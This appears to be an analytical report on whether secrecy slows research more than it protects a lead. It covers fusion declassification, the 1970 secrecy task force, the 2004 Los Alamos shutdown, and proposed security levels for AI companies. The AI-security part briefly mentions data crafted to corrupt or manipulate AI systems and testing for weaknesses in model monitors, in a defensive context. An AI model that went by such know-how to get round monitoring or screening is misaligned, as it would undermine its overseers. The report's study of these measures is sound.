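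Declassification also made it easier for new laboratories to start fusion research. The American Institute of Physics connects this period with the growth of fusion research in Britain and the spread of laboratories at universities and national institutes. Some of that growth had already begun, with France starting a program in 1955 and Italy and West Germany following in 1957. But once the three leading countries had published their work, these newcomers no longer had to repeat all of it.

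Openness did not keep the United States ahead. In 1966 the US Atomic Energy Commission judged the Soviet fusion effort to be twice the size of the American one overall, and about four times as large in theoretical work. The Soviets also had more major experimental machines, and a greater variety. Their larger effort is a simpler explanation for this than anything they learned from American papers.

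The Americans then benefited from openness because they were behind. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that their tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that confines hot gas with magnetic fields, had performed far better than Western devices. British physicists took their own instruments to Moscow the next year and confirmed the result. Princeton soon converted its main machine into a tokamak. If the secrecy of the early 1950s had continued, American researchers might have spent several more years on worse designs. The exchange sped up fusion research as a whole, but it also helped the Americans catch up faster, which a company trying to protect its lead would want to prevent its rivals from doing.

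### The 1970 task force on secrecy

In late 1969 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force to examine what the military should classify. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired it, and its members had long experience of secret work. They included Edward Teller, who was famous for his part in the hydrogen bomb. In July 1970 the task force reported that the classification system needed "major surgery" (Defense Science Board, 1970).

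The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average. For vital information, it advised against counting on more than one year. Rivals might spy, discover the same thing independently or learn of it some other way. The members offered no tally of past secrets to support these figures, which rest on their judgment as experienced insiders.

They wanted the government to leave most research open and to protect detailed designs and special manufacturing techniques, much as companies do. They thought that classifying less, and for shorter periods, could cut the volume of classified technical information by perhaps 90 percent and let officials guard the rest more strictly. They also wanted officials deciding what to classify to weigh how much secrecy would delay an enemy against how much openness might speed up the United States.

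The task force was especially critical of "special access" rules, which admit only a short list of people to a program. It thought these rules would probably seriously impede difficult technical work. It examined one such program, Eighth Card, and concluded that the rules should never have applied to it. It accepted that such restrictions might have worked in the Second World War, when most of the best scientists worked full time on secret research and even a closed program could draw on varied talent. But by 1970 many of the most competent people had little or no connection with military research.

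The laboratories that did highly classified work were also finding it harder to attract the most brilliant people, and one member predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre within a decade. Secrecy was only part of the reason, since many academics avoided military work in 1970 because they opposed the Vietnam War.

The task force compared progress in nuclear weapons, which was kept secret, with progress in technologies developed openly. The United States and the Soviet Union took elaborate measures to protect the hydrogen bomb, but Britain and China built their own without long delays. In 1946, by contrast, the US government decided to release its wartime research on microwave electronics and computers. According to the task force, the American lead in both fields then grew greatly. Work on civilian nuclear reactors also sped up after the government declassified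 that field in the mid-1950s. The members doubted that the transistor would have developed as successfully without open research.

Some members would have gone much further. The task force noted that the country might gain more than it lost from complete openness, adopted "unilaterally, if necessary", but agreed that this was impractical because the country would not accept such a policy for defense work. It also listed things that should stay secret, such as operational plans, intelligence sources and the weaknesses of weapons in service. People who quote the remark on unilateral openness as a recommendation therefore overstate it.

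In remarks for a 1989 meeting at Livermore, Teller was still arguing for less secrecy. He concluded that American secrecy practices did not seem to have been effective, and he proposed a limit on how long information could stay secret. But he wanted to protect the precise technical details that mattered to military operations, according to OSTI's *Dr. Edward Teller's Remarks on Secrecy*.

### Security by accomplishment

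The view that a country protects itself better by advancing quickly than by hiding its work dates from the end of the Second World War. In November 1945 the physicist Louis Ridenour called the two policies "security by achievement" and "security by concealment". *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* quotes a 1946 report on America's wartime research. The report noted that enemy scientists had often independently discovered techniques the Americans were guarding, and concluded that secrecy had "merely slowed down our own production and decreased our time advantage".

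The argument returned in 1982, when the Reagan administration wanted tighter control over what American scientists published and told foreigners. Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, complained that scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union had mostly gone one way and that the Soviets used them to collect militarily useful information. The Defense Department and the National Academy of Sciences agreed to have a 19-member panel study the problem. The physicist Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, led the panel, and intelligence officers gave it secret briefings.

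The panel's report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), became known as the Corson report. In its best-known sentence, quoted that October in The Harvard Crimson's *Behind Closed Doors* (1982), the panel recommended "a strategy of security by accomplishment" and called open scientific communication an essential part of technological accomplishment. The panel acknowledged that openness would give adversaries some useful information in the short term, but accepted this risk because it expected larger long-term benefits for American military technology.

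The Corson panel concentrated on university research, where scientists had always published freely, and set aside the proprietary concerns of industry. Its conclusion therefore does not imply that companies should reveal their production methods. The panel also allowed limited restrictions in a narrow gray area of fast-moving technologies that had direct military uses, would quickly benefit the Soviet military, and were hard for the Soviets to get elsewhere. Advanced AI arguably fits much of that description, with another rival in place of the Soviet Union, so the report gives little support to leaving the most valuable AI research unprotected.

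The choice between secrecy and openness also depends on how soon the lead will matter. In 1945 a committee advising on the release of Manhattan Project research saw good reasons to control much scientific information if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that such control would weaken the country disastrously in perhaps twenty years. A company that expects the decisive period in AI to last only a few years might reasonably accept some long-term damage to protect its lead now.

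### Whether secrecy slows its owner more than its rival

Secrecy lengthens a lead only if it slows the follower more than it slows the leader. Suppose two laboratories would advance at the same speed without secrecy, and secrecy sets the leader back one month a year. If it sets the follower back three months a year, because the follower can no longer read the leader's work, the lead grows by two months a year. If the follower steals all of the leader's work and isn't slowed at all, the lead shrinks by one month a year.

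The 1970 task force expected something close to the case in which theft succeeds. It thought classification might work better against friends than against enemies, because friends would respect the rules and enemies would spy. This argument applies only to secrecy that spies can get past. If a hardened project could stop a state's spies, the same slowdown might be worth accepting.

Security may slow research considerably even if it keeps the secrets safe. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* cites an estimate that information security can account for up to half the cost of a classified development project. The chapter notes that such costs have never been well measured. Spending half the money on security also would not necessarily halve the speed of research.

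The owner can also lose time to foreign rivals who face no such restrictions. Gross reports that during the Second World War, American research contractors worried that secrecy orders would hold back their inventions while foreign companies reached the world market first. However, he did not measure how quickly foreign firms advanced. His results, like those on the scientists of 1914, are evidence that isolation slows research, but they do not show whether it slows the owner more than the rival.

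Computing seems to be the best evidence for the task force's view, but factors other than openness may explain much of the US lead. Computer companies could sell to banks, insurers and airlines, and these sales helped pay for the next generation of machines. Hydrogen bombs had no comparable commercial market. The United States also came out of the war with its industry intact, while its main competitors had to rebuild theirs. Its lead in computing might have grown considerably even if the government had released less in 1946, though secrecy would have made it harder for civilian companies to enter the business.

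Computing was not fully open either. Scientists published their research, but manufacturers kept many production methods to themselves, and from about 1950 the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology, including computers, to the Soviet bloc. This mix is close to the selective secrecy the task force proposed, so the history of computing supports that proposal better than it supports complete openness.

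The comparison with hydrogen bombs is also less clear than the task force suggested. China tested one in June 1967, 32 months after its first atomic bomb, whereas the United States had taken more than seven years between the two. Secrecy evidently did not slow China much once it had an atomic bomb. But France, which the task force did not mention, took eight and a half years. French physicists had trouble finding a workable design, so secrecy may have delayed them for a long time. China's hydrogen bomb still came more than 14 years after the first American hydrogen bomb. These dates also depended on the supply of nuclear material and how much effort each government made.

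Secrecy may have hurt a rival badly in at least one case. During the Second World War, German scientists measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, got the wrong value and largely gave up on graphite as a reactor material. American scientists had the right value but didn't publish it. They built their reactors with graphite, while the Germans relied on scarce heavy water. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* judges that publication would probably have made the German research more successful. Historians disagree about how much it would have helped, because some German scientists suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and the army considered pure graphite too expensive. Even so, keeping one number secret did the Americans very little harm, since the scientists who needed it could still share it.

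Openness can also help followers a great deal. Bell Laboratories invented the transistor, then taught other companies how to make it and licensed the patents to them. One licensee was the small Japanese firm that became Sony, and within a few years Japanese companies were selling large numbers of transistor radios to Americans. The Soviet Union did less well by copying. In the late 1960s it decided to base its main computer family on an IBM design from 1964, and by the time the first copies appeared in the early 1970s, IBM had introduced the next generation. A follower that depends on the leader's work saves effort but stays behind, and it would slow down if that work became secret.

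After a 1955 conference where American and Soviet scientists discussed atomic energy, Seitz and the physicist Eugene Wigner warned that the United States would find it very hard to stay ahead if the other side learned everything the Americans knew and revealed little in return. Soviet secrecy reduced this danger because it led Soviet laboratories to duplicate each other's work and adopt new methods slowly. A rival whose researchers share ideas freely among themselves but hide them from foreigners would gain more from American openness than the Soviet Union did.

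A year of secrecy can matter more in AI than it did for weapons in 1970. A new weapon often took many years to develop, so keeping an idea secret for one year might do little to delay a rival's deployment. But if an AI company is only a year ahead, a year of secrecy can protect its whole lead. The task force thought secrecy was usually most valuable for protecting a technological lead during development, and warned that such a lead would be temporary unless "each advance is followed by another".

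## The Los Alamos shutdown of 2004

In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory stopped nearly all work at the lab because two classified computer disks seemed to be missing and a laser had injured a student. Some activities took ten months to return to normal. Los Alamos had worked under government secrecy since the Manhattan Project, so its staff were already used to classified-grade security. They lost the time because their managers changed a working laboratory's operations all at once.

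### The order to stop work

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the shutdown in *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005). Staff reported the disks missing on July 7. A week later a laser partly blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing the required eye protection. On July 15 the director, Peter Nanos, halted all work with classified disks and removable drives, and the next day he halted everything except activities managers considered critical. Thousands of employees had to leave their normal work to search for the disks, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*.

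Managers divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities and gave each a risk level. Before low-risk work such as office tasks and unclassified computing could restart, supervisors had to meet every employee individually and confirm that the employee had completed the required reading and training. For riskier work, each team had to assess its own problems, satisfy a review board and get approval from both the director and the government's local manager. Work involving classified disks also needed approval from the deputy secretary of energy.

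| Risk level | Activities | Share approved to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | 75 percent by July 31, all by August 18 |
| Moderate | 25 | 83 percent by October 25, all by December 16 |
| High | 18 | 21 percent by October 25, 47 percent by December 16, 78 percent by February 3, all by May 27, 2005 |

The two missing disks had never existed. The laboratory's records contained inventory numbers for them, and employees later falsified the records to hide the mistake. The laboratory said it might have solved the mystery quickly if two employees had not signed an inventory sheet without checking. It fired both of them.

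An accurate inventory might not have prevented the whole shutdown, though. Senior managers told GAO that they were worried about the rise in reportable safety, security and environmental incidents, from 81 in fiscal year 2002 to 98 in the year to June 2004. During the shutdown, the laboratory's teams found 430 problems that they had to fix before restarting and another 3,047 that could wait.

### Why the cost estimates differ

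Los Alamos estimated that the shutdown cost $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons laboratories, put the upper limit at $370 million. Both estimates relied on indirect methods because the laboratory had not recorded how much time its staff spent on the shutdown.

GAO illustrates the difference with an imaginary unit that pays $10,000 a day in wages and spends 40 percent of its time on low-risk work, 50 percent on moderate-risk work and 10 percent on high-risk work. Los Alamos would count a daily loss of $6,000 once the low-risk work restarted, and $1,000 once the moderate-risk work also restarted. NNSA would count the full $10,000 until the last high-risk activity restarted, because it could not verify who was doing what.

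NNSA also counted the costs of administrators who were back at work while the scientists they supported were not, and Los Alamos did not. Including these costs would have raised the laboratory's estimate to about $155 million. GAO concluded that the laboratory's figure was too low, and NNSA officials acknowledged that theirs was too high. The University of California, which operated the laboratory, had a reason to prefer the low figure. The Los Angeles Times' *UC May Have to Chip In for Lab Closure* reported that the government might refuse to reimburse some of the cost.

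Los Alamos spent about $2 billion a year, so the two estimates equal about three weeks and a little over two months of its normal spending. That is only a rough guide to how much research it lost. Some scientists who could not do experiments wrote papers or worked through a backlog of low-risk projects, so part of their time was still useful. But neither estimate includes the later cost of delayed programs or of fixing the 3,047 remaining problems.

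### Delays and recovery

The shutdown delayed weapons programs most, because they relied on hazardous experiments that took longest to restart. The table lists some of the delays program officials reported to GAO.

| Work | Effect of the shutdown |
|---|---|
| Refurbishing the Navy's W76 warhead | Final design review three months late, but no change to the date for the first finished warhead |
| Repairing an X-ray machine used to study mock weapons as they implode | Completion six months late |
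| Classified computer simulation | Two months' stoppage; three of 13 goals for the year missed, then met by March 2005 |
| Building satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions | Four months late, partly because of a design problem and a recall of parts |
| Testing equipment for dismantling plutonium weapon parts | Start ten months late according to the laboratory, 18 according to NNSA |

Other organizations lost time too. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, could not build 300 planned weapon components because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a part. The Air Force could not ask Los Alamos engineers what to do about a recalled part in its satellite sensors.

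Almost all the programs had recovered by the end of September 2005, according to their managers, and the weapons programs had changed only one major delivery date. They recovered by working overtime, sending staff to other laboratories and doing the most urgent tests first. They also cancelled less important tests and left less time to analyze results. One plan required workers to make a year's worth of plutonium weapon cores in ten months. If a test had given a surprising result, there would have been little time to change the design, but the tests completed by the time of GAO's review had mostly agreed with predictions.

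An AI company in a race would probably find it harder to recover. The weapons programs had spare time in their schedules that could absorb a two-month stoppage without delaying the final product. A company already working as fast as it can has no spare time, so its rival gains the two months.

GAO found that the shutdown had little effect on the laboratory's chemical, environmental and energy research, partly because these projects had few critical deadlines. This may understate the loss, because a discovery can be delayed by two months without any deadline being missed.

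### The share due to security

GAO did not divide the cost between safety and security, and the laboratory's risk levels make that difficult. The high-risk group included work with nuclear materials and work with classified disks, and the same reviews covered both safety and security risks.

The dates help a little in separating security delays from safety delays. Work with classified disks stopped on July 15, and the last of the new disk libraries received approval to open on January 27, more than six months later. Most of the work still restricted after that was probably held up by safety concerns, including explosive tests that had continued under special supervision. Classified simulation posed little physical danger, so its two-month stoppage was probably due mainly to security. Security also caused delays at Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas. Pantex needed hazard data that Los Alamos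 stored on classified disks, and its safety studies for two weapons finished about three and six months late.

Other sites provide a better comparison. On July 23 the Energy Department ordered every site that used such disks to stop using them until it had counted and secured them. Almost all resumed within six weeks, and together they reported costs of $13.2 million. Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory with an annual budget of more than $1.5 billion, reported $4.7 million, about one day's spending.

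These costs are mostly the sites' own estimates, and they cover taking inventory and training staff more than lost research. Los Alamos also had more serious problems with its disks. Still, the gap suggests that a laboratory could check its disks without losing weeks of work. Los Alamos lost far more because it stopped nearly everything and reviewed each activity before letting it restart.

The shutdown also failed to end the security breaches. In 2006 a contract employee unlawfully took classified information out of the laboratory, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008).

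### The security measures of 1999

Los Alamos had already been through one abrupt tightening of security. Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* reported that in May 1999 a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox called the Energy Department's security completely inadequate and said this had made it possible for China to obtain classified information. The government suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, of giving China nuclear secrets. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information.

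Officials had evidence of security problems beyond the one suspect. In June 1999 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed about 115 reports and investigations from the previous twenty years and found that they had repeatedly identified the same serious weaknesses at the weapons laboratories. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson appointed a "security czar", ordered lie-detector tests for key staff and adopted a policy of "zero tolerance" for security violations.

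An incident the next year strengthened the officials' case. On May 7, 2000, staff at Los Alamos noticed that two hard drives holding nuclear weapons data were missing from a vault. The rules required them to report the loss within eight hours, but senior managers did not learn of it until June 1. The drives turned up behind a photocopier on June 16. The chairman of the presidential board's panel argued that the department had done too little about its findings, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000).

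The government asked two former members of Congress to review the incident. Baker and Hamilton (2000), in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, welcomed the higher priority given to security but found that the Lee case, a recent fire and the investigation of the missing drives had together "devastated morale and productivity". Federal agents were questioning scientists, some of whom had taken second mortgages to pay their lawyers. Much of the harm therefore came from a criminal investigation, which stricter security need not involve. But some rules obstructed research directly. Employees could not run some programs they needed because these took longer than the time between bathroom breaks.

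Baker and Hamilton also warned that the laboratory was losing its ability to attract and keep talented people. One employee told them that the laboratory had lost half its computing scientists in three years because of the emphasis on punishment. The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* (2000) reported that more candidates were turning down jobs there, but it attributed the departures from the main computing group to better offers from private companies. Many of these people might have left anyway, because 2000 was the height of the internet boom. Baker and Hamilton spoke with many insiders but did not measure the laboratory's output, so they could not say how much research it had lost.

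In 2002 the Commission on Science and Security, a 19-member group chaired by former deputy secretary of defense John Hamre, reached a similar conclusion about the whole department. It found that cooperation between scientists and security staff had been "badly damaged", and that the department set its security budget without considering how much science would be lost because of the measures. Hamre's article *Science and Security at Risk*, in Issues in Science and Technology, called many of the new measures "misguided or misapplied". The department had applied them even to laboratories that did no secret work. He wanted it to guard a few sensitive "islands" well instead of protecting the whole "ocean" of research around them.

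The commission thought good security was possible without worse science. The scientists and security officials it met disagreed about which information needed protection and how much, but none of the scientists considered protecting secrets unimportant, and none of the officials thought scientists could do without outside colleagues. According to AIP, the department said it had begun to carry out 39 of the commission's 45 recommendations, but the Los Alamos shutdown came only two years later.

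Harsh punishment may have contributed to that shutdown. Baker and Hamilton had urged the department to drop zero tolerance, because people who feared prosecution would hide their mistakes. In 2004 employees hid mistakes they had made with the inventory of the two disks. Union officials said staff often failed to report missing drives for fear of retaliation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Procedures at Los Alamos Questioned*. However, laboratory officials told GAO that staff disregarded procedures because of a long-standing belief that safety precautions were too cumbersome and not really necessary. A project that relaxed its punishments would still have to deal with that belief.

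### A large transition cost with a small slowdown

Some of the rules introduced in the 2004 shutdown outlasted it. Los Alamos destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central libraries, where security specialists controlled them and counted them daily at first, then weekly. Scientists who had kept disks nearby now had to get them from a library. Nobody measured how much this slowed research, but the effect was probably small, since most programs caught up within months while the new rules were in force. The overtime and the cancelled tests may have hidden some of the slowdown.

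The simulation group is the closest match to AI research because its scientists worked mainly on computers. Suppose an AI company with a 12-month lead stops its research for two months, as that group did, while its nearest rival keeps working. The company's lead falls to ten months. If the new rules then slow its research by 2 percent, it loses about another quarter of a month each year.

A two-month stoppage loses as much time as a 2 percent slowdown does over 100 months, or more than eight years. With a 20 percent slowdown, the losses are equal after only ten months. In a race that lasts two or three years, a company with light rules should therefore worry most about how it introduces them, while one with heavy rules should worry most about how they affect daily work.

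A company's transition could delay its research by more or less than two months. Los Alamos already had guarded buildings, classified networks and staff with security clearances, which an ordinary company would have to acquire. But a company could prepare much of this before it changed how anyone worked, and it would not have to restart plutonium or explosives experiments. It could also stop only the work that was unsafe to continue, as the other weapons laboratories did in 2004 and as AI companies tried to do when they paused some of their work in 2026.

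## What the proposed standards for AI would change in a researcher's work

At Los Alamos in 2004, switching to new rules took far more time than following them. Under the strictest standards for AI companies, following the rules could take more time than the switch, because they would change how researchers get information, write code, talk and travel every day. Two designs are detailed enough to show how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list controls for protecting algorithmic insights at each of RAND's five levels. Thiergart and colleagues describe the network a company would need to protect its most important models from a state that makes stealing them a top priority. Both groups discuss the burden on research but give no figure for it.

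### One experiment at four levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate their levels with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who helps choose the data her company trains its models on. Another team has a secret training recipe that needs much less computing power than competitors use. Chen wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. At a company with no compartments, she messages a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.

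RAND's story ends when Chen has her answer. If she then wanted to test a new mix of data, she would have to find software, write code, run the test and discuss the result.

At level 2, Chen asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader, who sends her a summary. She might wait an afternoon. The company has no formal compartments and relies on managers to decide who needs to know what. The rest of her experiment hardly changes, although she needs approval for a new browser extension and can't discuss the recipe in a personal messaging app.

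At level 3, the recipe belongs to a compartment with a codeword and an access list, and Chen isn't on the list. The compartment's owner has to authorize the transfer, and a researcher with access writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. Because this is the first transfer between the two teams, it also triggers a monitoring alert.

She then needs a function from a newer version of a software package. The company has frozen the versions of outside software that its key workloads use, so somebody must review the new version first. Freezing versions also helps researchers, because a package can't change between two experiments and spoil the comparison. Many research teams freeze versions anyway, so the main added burden is the review.

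At level 4, two people from the recipe's compartment must approve Chen's request. The company marks her copy of the summary so it can trace a leak, and any document she writes from it carries the same restrictions. She leaves her phone outside the secure area. Working copies of sensitive data expire automatically, so if she returns months later to check an odd result, she may have to ask for the data again.

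Level 4 also prohibits AI coding assistants that send code to an outside vendor. A company with a strong model of its own can run a copy inside the building, so it loses less than a company that depends on a competitor's assistant. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an in-house assistant with broad access to the code might reveal one compartment's secrets to people in another. The company may have to give each compartment a separate assistant that has seen only that compartment's code, which would make it less useful.

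At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes to administrators who are allowed to know that the recipe exists but not to see its technical content. Two researchers inside the compartment write the summary, and a security officer reviews it. The summary then travels on a storage device to a handoff point, under a rule that two people must be present. If it omits something she needs, she has to go through the same process again.

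The proposed standards would let a researcher work in only one of the most sensitive compartments at a time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this rule particularly challenging for AI research, where one person often needs to combine insights from several areas. A researcher who changes compartments may also have to wait out a cooling-off period. If the company treated both Chen's data and the full recipe as top secrets, nobody could know both.

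The table gives the rules that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add for insights at some other points in her work.

| Activity | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using outside software | Approved browser extensions only | Frozen versions, with a review before updates | Also a current list of every component and its known flaws | Sensitive workloads run only on formally verified systems software |
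| Using an AI coding assistant | No special rule | No special rule | Only assistants that run locally | Only assistants that run locally |
| Working away from the office | Allowed on managed devices | Allowed on company-managed devices | Only from a few approved fixed locations | Prohibited |
| Traveling | No special rule | No special rule | Prior approval for foreign trips | Restricted, and prohibited for some roles or destinations |
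| Publishing or posting online | No special rule | No special rule | Security review where sensitive work might come up | The same review, and no discussion of insights outside secure areas |

The level 5 rule on formally verified software could be one of the most expensive. Such software comes with a mathematical proof that it behaves as its designers specified. Very little of what AI researchers use runs on such systems today, so a company would probably have to adapt or rebuild many of its tools. Replacing a popular outside package with an in-house version also has a security drawback, because thousands of users have had a chance to find faults in the popular package, while the new one may contain faults nobody has noticed.

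Some of these controls delay work, and others remove an option. If Chen has to wait two days for a review, she still gets her software. But if she sees only a summary of the recipe, she may never learn why the recipe responds to data as it does, and the reason might have suggested a better experiment. Chicago's scientists had the same problem during the Manhattan Project, when outside groups sent them isolated questions. The company could use its records to measure how long Chen waited, but not to identify an experiment she never thought of.

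Waiting for approval slows research more when each step needs the result of the last. Suppose each of Chen's experiments takes ten working days and builds on the one before. If approvals add two days to each, ten experiments take 120 days instead of 100, and her pace falls by about 17 percent. She loses less if she has a second project to work on while she waits.

The same wait for approval slows research more when experiments are shorter. If AI assistants reduce each experiment to two days and each approval still takes two, the slowdown is 50 percent. A company that automates much of its research would also have to speed up its approvals, or its researchers would spend much of their time waiting for them.

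### Why insights cost more to protect than weights

RAND's proposed rules keep model weights off laptops from security level 2 onward. A researcher can still use the model by sending requests to a server, and she rarely needs a copy of the file. But she has to know at least part of an insight to use it, and she takes that knowledge home with her.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, including six with no close equivalent in the earlier report on weights. A spy might approach a former employee, draw a researcher into talking about work or read a screen over someone's shoulder. Participants in the RAND workshop consistently gave human spying the highest priority, so level 4 requires people with access to the most sensitive insights to disclose any relationship that could expose them to pressure.

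Many insights also lack the protection that model weights get from their size. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong connection between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't assume that its best ideas will be the complicated ones.

A company could reduce the burden by strictly protecting only a few insights. Some insights give an advantage for only weeks before somebody else finds them, and level 5 controls on those would probably lose the company more time than they saved. If the company could identify the few that would stay valuable for years, most of its researchers could work at level 2 or 3. But it would have to judge an idea's importance early, often before anyone has tested it at full scale, because many people may have heard about the idea by the time its importance is clear.

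The two designs come from people with different views of compartmentalization. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it the central principle for protecting insights. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, argued in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, that the division of knowledge typical of US government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Thiergart also called US security clearances too slow for the industry. The task force's standard accordingly puts its strictest technical rules around the weights, and its first draft does not set out separate compartments for different research ideas. This spares researchers like Chen many requests for summaries, but it could let an insider learn much more.

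### An isolated network with enclaves for weights

Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. All work on the protected models takes place on one network with no outside connections. The network can join offices in a city to distant data centers through encrypted links. It contains *weight enclaves*, small isolated areas for the systems that use the protected weights directly. Researchers train and run the models in these enclaves and study their internal workings there.

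Inside an enclave, a researcher can't type a few lines of code and run them immediately. The company must first test all code and sign it cryptographically, which lets the machines check that nobody has altered it. If she makes a small mistake, the company must test and sign the code again after she fixes it.

Researchers can try out ideas quickly in the rest of the network, where they can use confined machines with limited privileges to run code that has not passed full human review. Chen could test her data mix there on a smaller, less sensitive model, then submit finished code for the full training run. This division should avoid much of the delay for people whose early results carry over to larger models, but it helps much less with questions that researchers can study only on the newest model.

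The enclaves also have a physical limit on how much data can leave them per second, so even a spy who gets past every other defense can't get the weights out in a reasonable time. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the limit, because it depends on the size of the model and how long the company wants a theft to take.

Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes and the limit on outgoing data is one megabit per second. Copying the weights out would take about six months even if nobody else used the connection. The same connection could carry about 30,000 tokens of plain text per second, which is plenty for a few hundred people reading the model's answers. But 10,000 copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens per second, would need about 16 times the limit. To reduce this traffic, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers, or processing results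 inside the enclave and sending out only what people need.

A researcher who studies a model's internal workings would reach the limit much sooner. If the model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers for every token, recording them all takes about two megabytes per token. The connection would need 16 seconds to send the data for one token. She would have to do most of her analysis inside the enclave, where she can't write code interactively.

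The limit causes a larger problem for training across several sites. A company may want to combine data centers because no single one has enough electricity or chips for its largest training run. With the usual methods, the sites must exchange updates about as large as the model itself, many times an hour. But each enclave must stay within one facility, and enclaves may not connect to each other directly. Anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted storage devices.

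Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rule about physical devices may make training across sites infeasible. They suggest one speculative workaround, a form of reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) in which the sites exchange updates once a day on physical devices. They also leave open whether a long-distance link could withstand a state's attack, even with two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series. If it could, the rule might be unnecessary.

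If the rule limiting a training run to one data center stays, it could affect a company's lead more than any office procedure. Suppose a company and its rival each have three equal data centers. The rival can combine all three for one training run, while the company can use only one, so the company's largest run has a third of the computing power. The company can still use the other two for smaller models and experiments, but to match its rival's largest run it would need a much larger site, which could take years to build.

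The rules about people apply well beyond the enclaves. People may use the isolated network only from a Red Zone, a hardened area built to government standards for intelligence facilities. Only staff at the highest of five personnel levels may enter without an escort, and one of them must accompany anyone else the whole time. Two authorized people must be present at all times.

The highest personnel level is for people with custody of the weights. An ordinary researcher who works only in the wider network would therefore need either the same vetting or an escort. Thiergart and colleagues don't say how many people one escort may watch. If one can watch ten, a company with 500 such researchers needs 50 escorts on duty. If each researcher needs her own, that is probably impractical. An escorted researcher also couldn't work alone late at night, when many people like to check on an experiment.

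Red Zones may not contain wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment. Two teams in different cities could exchange files over the encrypted link, but they couldn't hold a video meeting inside their Red Zones to discuss a result.

The standards would also delay material from outside. New training data, code and documents that a model might read would first go to a separate staging area, where software would check them for content meant to corrupt or manipulate AI systems. People would then review at least a sample of what the software flags. Nobody can yet reliably detect such content when a capable attacker has made it, so a company would have to choose between strict filters, which lose time to false alarms, and looser ones, which increase the risk of sabotage.

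Automation could reduce some of these burdens. AI systems doing research inside the network would not need to travel, hold video meetings or have an escort. Thiergart and colleagues also allow protected models to write and run their own experiments on confined machines. The remaining human checks would then delay much faster work, as in Chen's two-day experiments.

### Controls that leave most researchers alone

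Some of the most elaborate controls would hardly affect a researcher's day. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want shielding against radio signals, sensors on server racks, encryption that could resist future quantum computers, and independent checks of hardware suppliers. The SL5 standard adds chips that decrypt data only inside the chip. Engineers and builders would do most of this work, and a researcher could run her experiments as usual afterward.

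These controls can still delay a project by making suitable chips harder to buy. Chip designers must include the new security features before manufacturing starts, and current commercial chips lack some of them. A company that insists on chips with these features may have to wait or manage with fewer, while its rivals buy whatever is available. The security rule would then leave the company's researchers short of computing power.

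At the RAND workshop, several experts with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding were necessary or worth the money, but most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against a state. This dispute matters less for keeping a lead than the one about compartments, because soundproofing and shielding mainly require money and construction time.

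A company can also adjust the rules to what each person needs. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes several kinds of access to sensitive material, from a carefully checked interface with a traffic limit for people who only need a model's answers to an isolated network for those who need the most flexible access. This would free many product engineers and support staff from the air gap, but the researchers who remain behind it are likely to be the ones whose work determines how fast the company advances.

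### The effect on safety research

People who think the AI field underestimates the drawbacks of strict security expect delays from approvals and from false alarms that lock a researcher out of her workspace until someone clears her. Researchers would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and see fewer results from other teams. Frequent interruptions and the separation of teams could also weaken the shared sense of purpose that helps a company move fast.

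They also worry that researchers could not freely use the newest models to speed up their work, because the company would not yet trust those models. This loss would be small while models are only a modest help, but very large once they match human researchers, which is when theft would be most harmful.

Safety research is expected to suffer most because much of it consists of testing the newest model directly. Researchers try to make it misbehave, train it in different ways to see how it responds, or look for weaknesses in the systems that monitor it. This work requires many people to have many kinds of access, which increases the security risk. Safety researchers could avoid the problem if they had theories that applied to any model, but they have few.

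However, people who make models more capable also need access to the newest weights, both to train the model further and to find out why a training run went wrong. Thiergart and colleagues list the study of models' internal workings among the tasks for weight enclaves, so the design itself would not exclude safety researchers. A company could also give them priority for time inside the enclaves.

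The claim is more convincing for safety researchers outside the company. A university group or an independent tester can now learn a lot from a model through an ordinary connection. If the company kept its newest model on an isolated network, outsiders would need vetting or an escort before they could test it. The company's teams would lose the outsiders' criticism as well as their labor.

Slower safety research can shorten a lead even if other research doesn't slow down. Suppose a company has a new model ready ten months before its rival but needs four months for safety testing, which leaves six months to spare. If security doubles the testing time, only two months are left, even though the model was ready just as early. The company could test less to keep the other four months, but that would defeat much of the purpose of having a lead.

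### How large the slowdown might be

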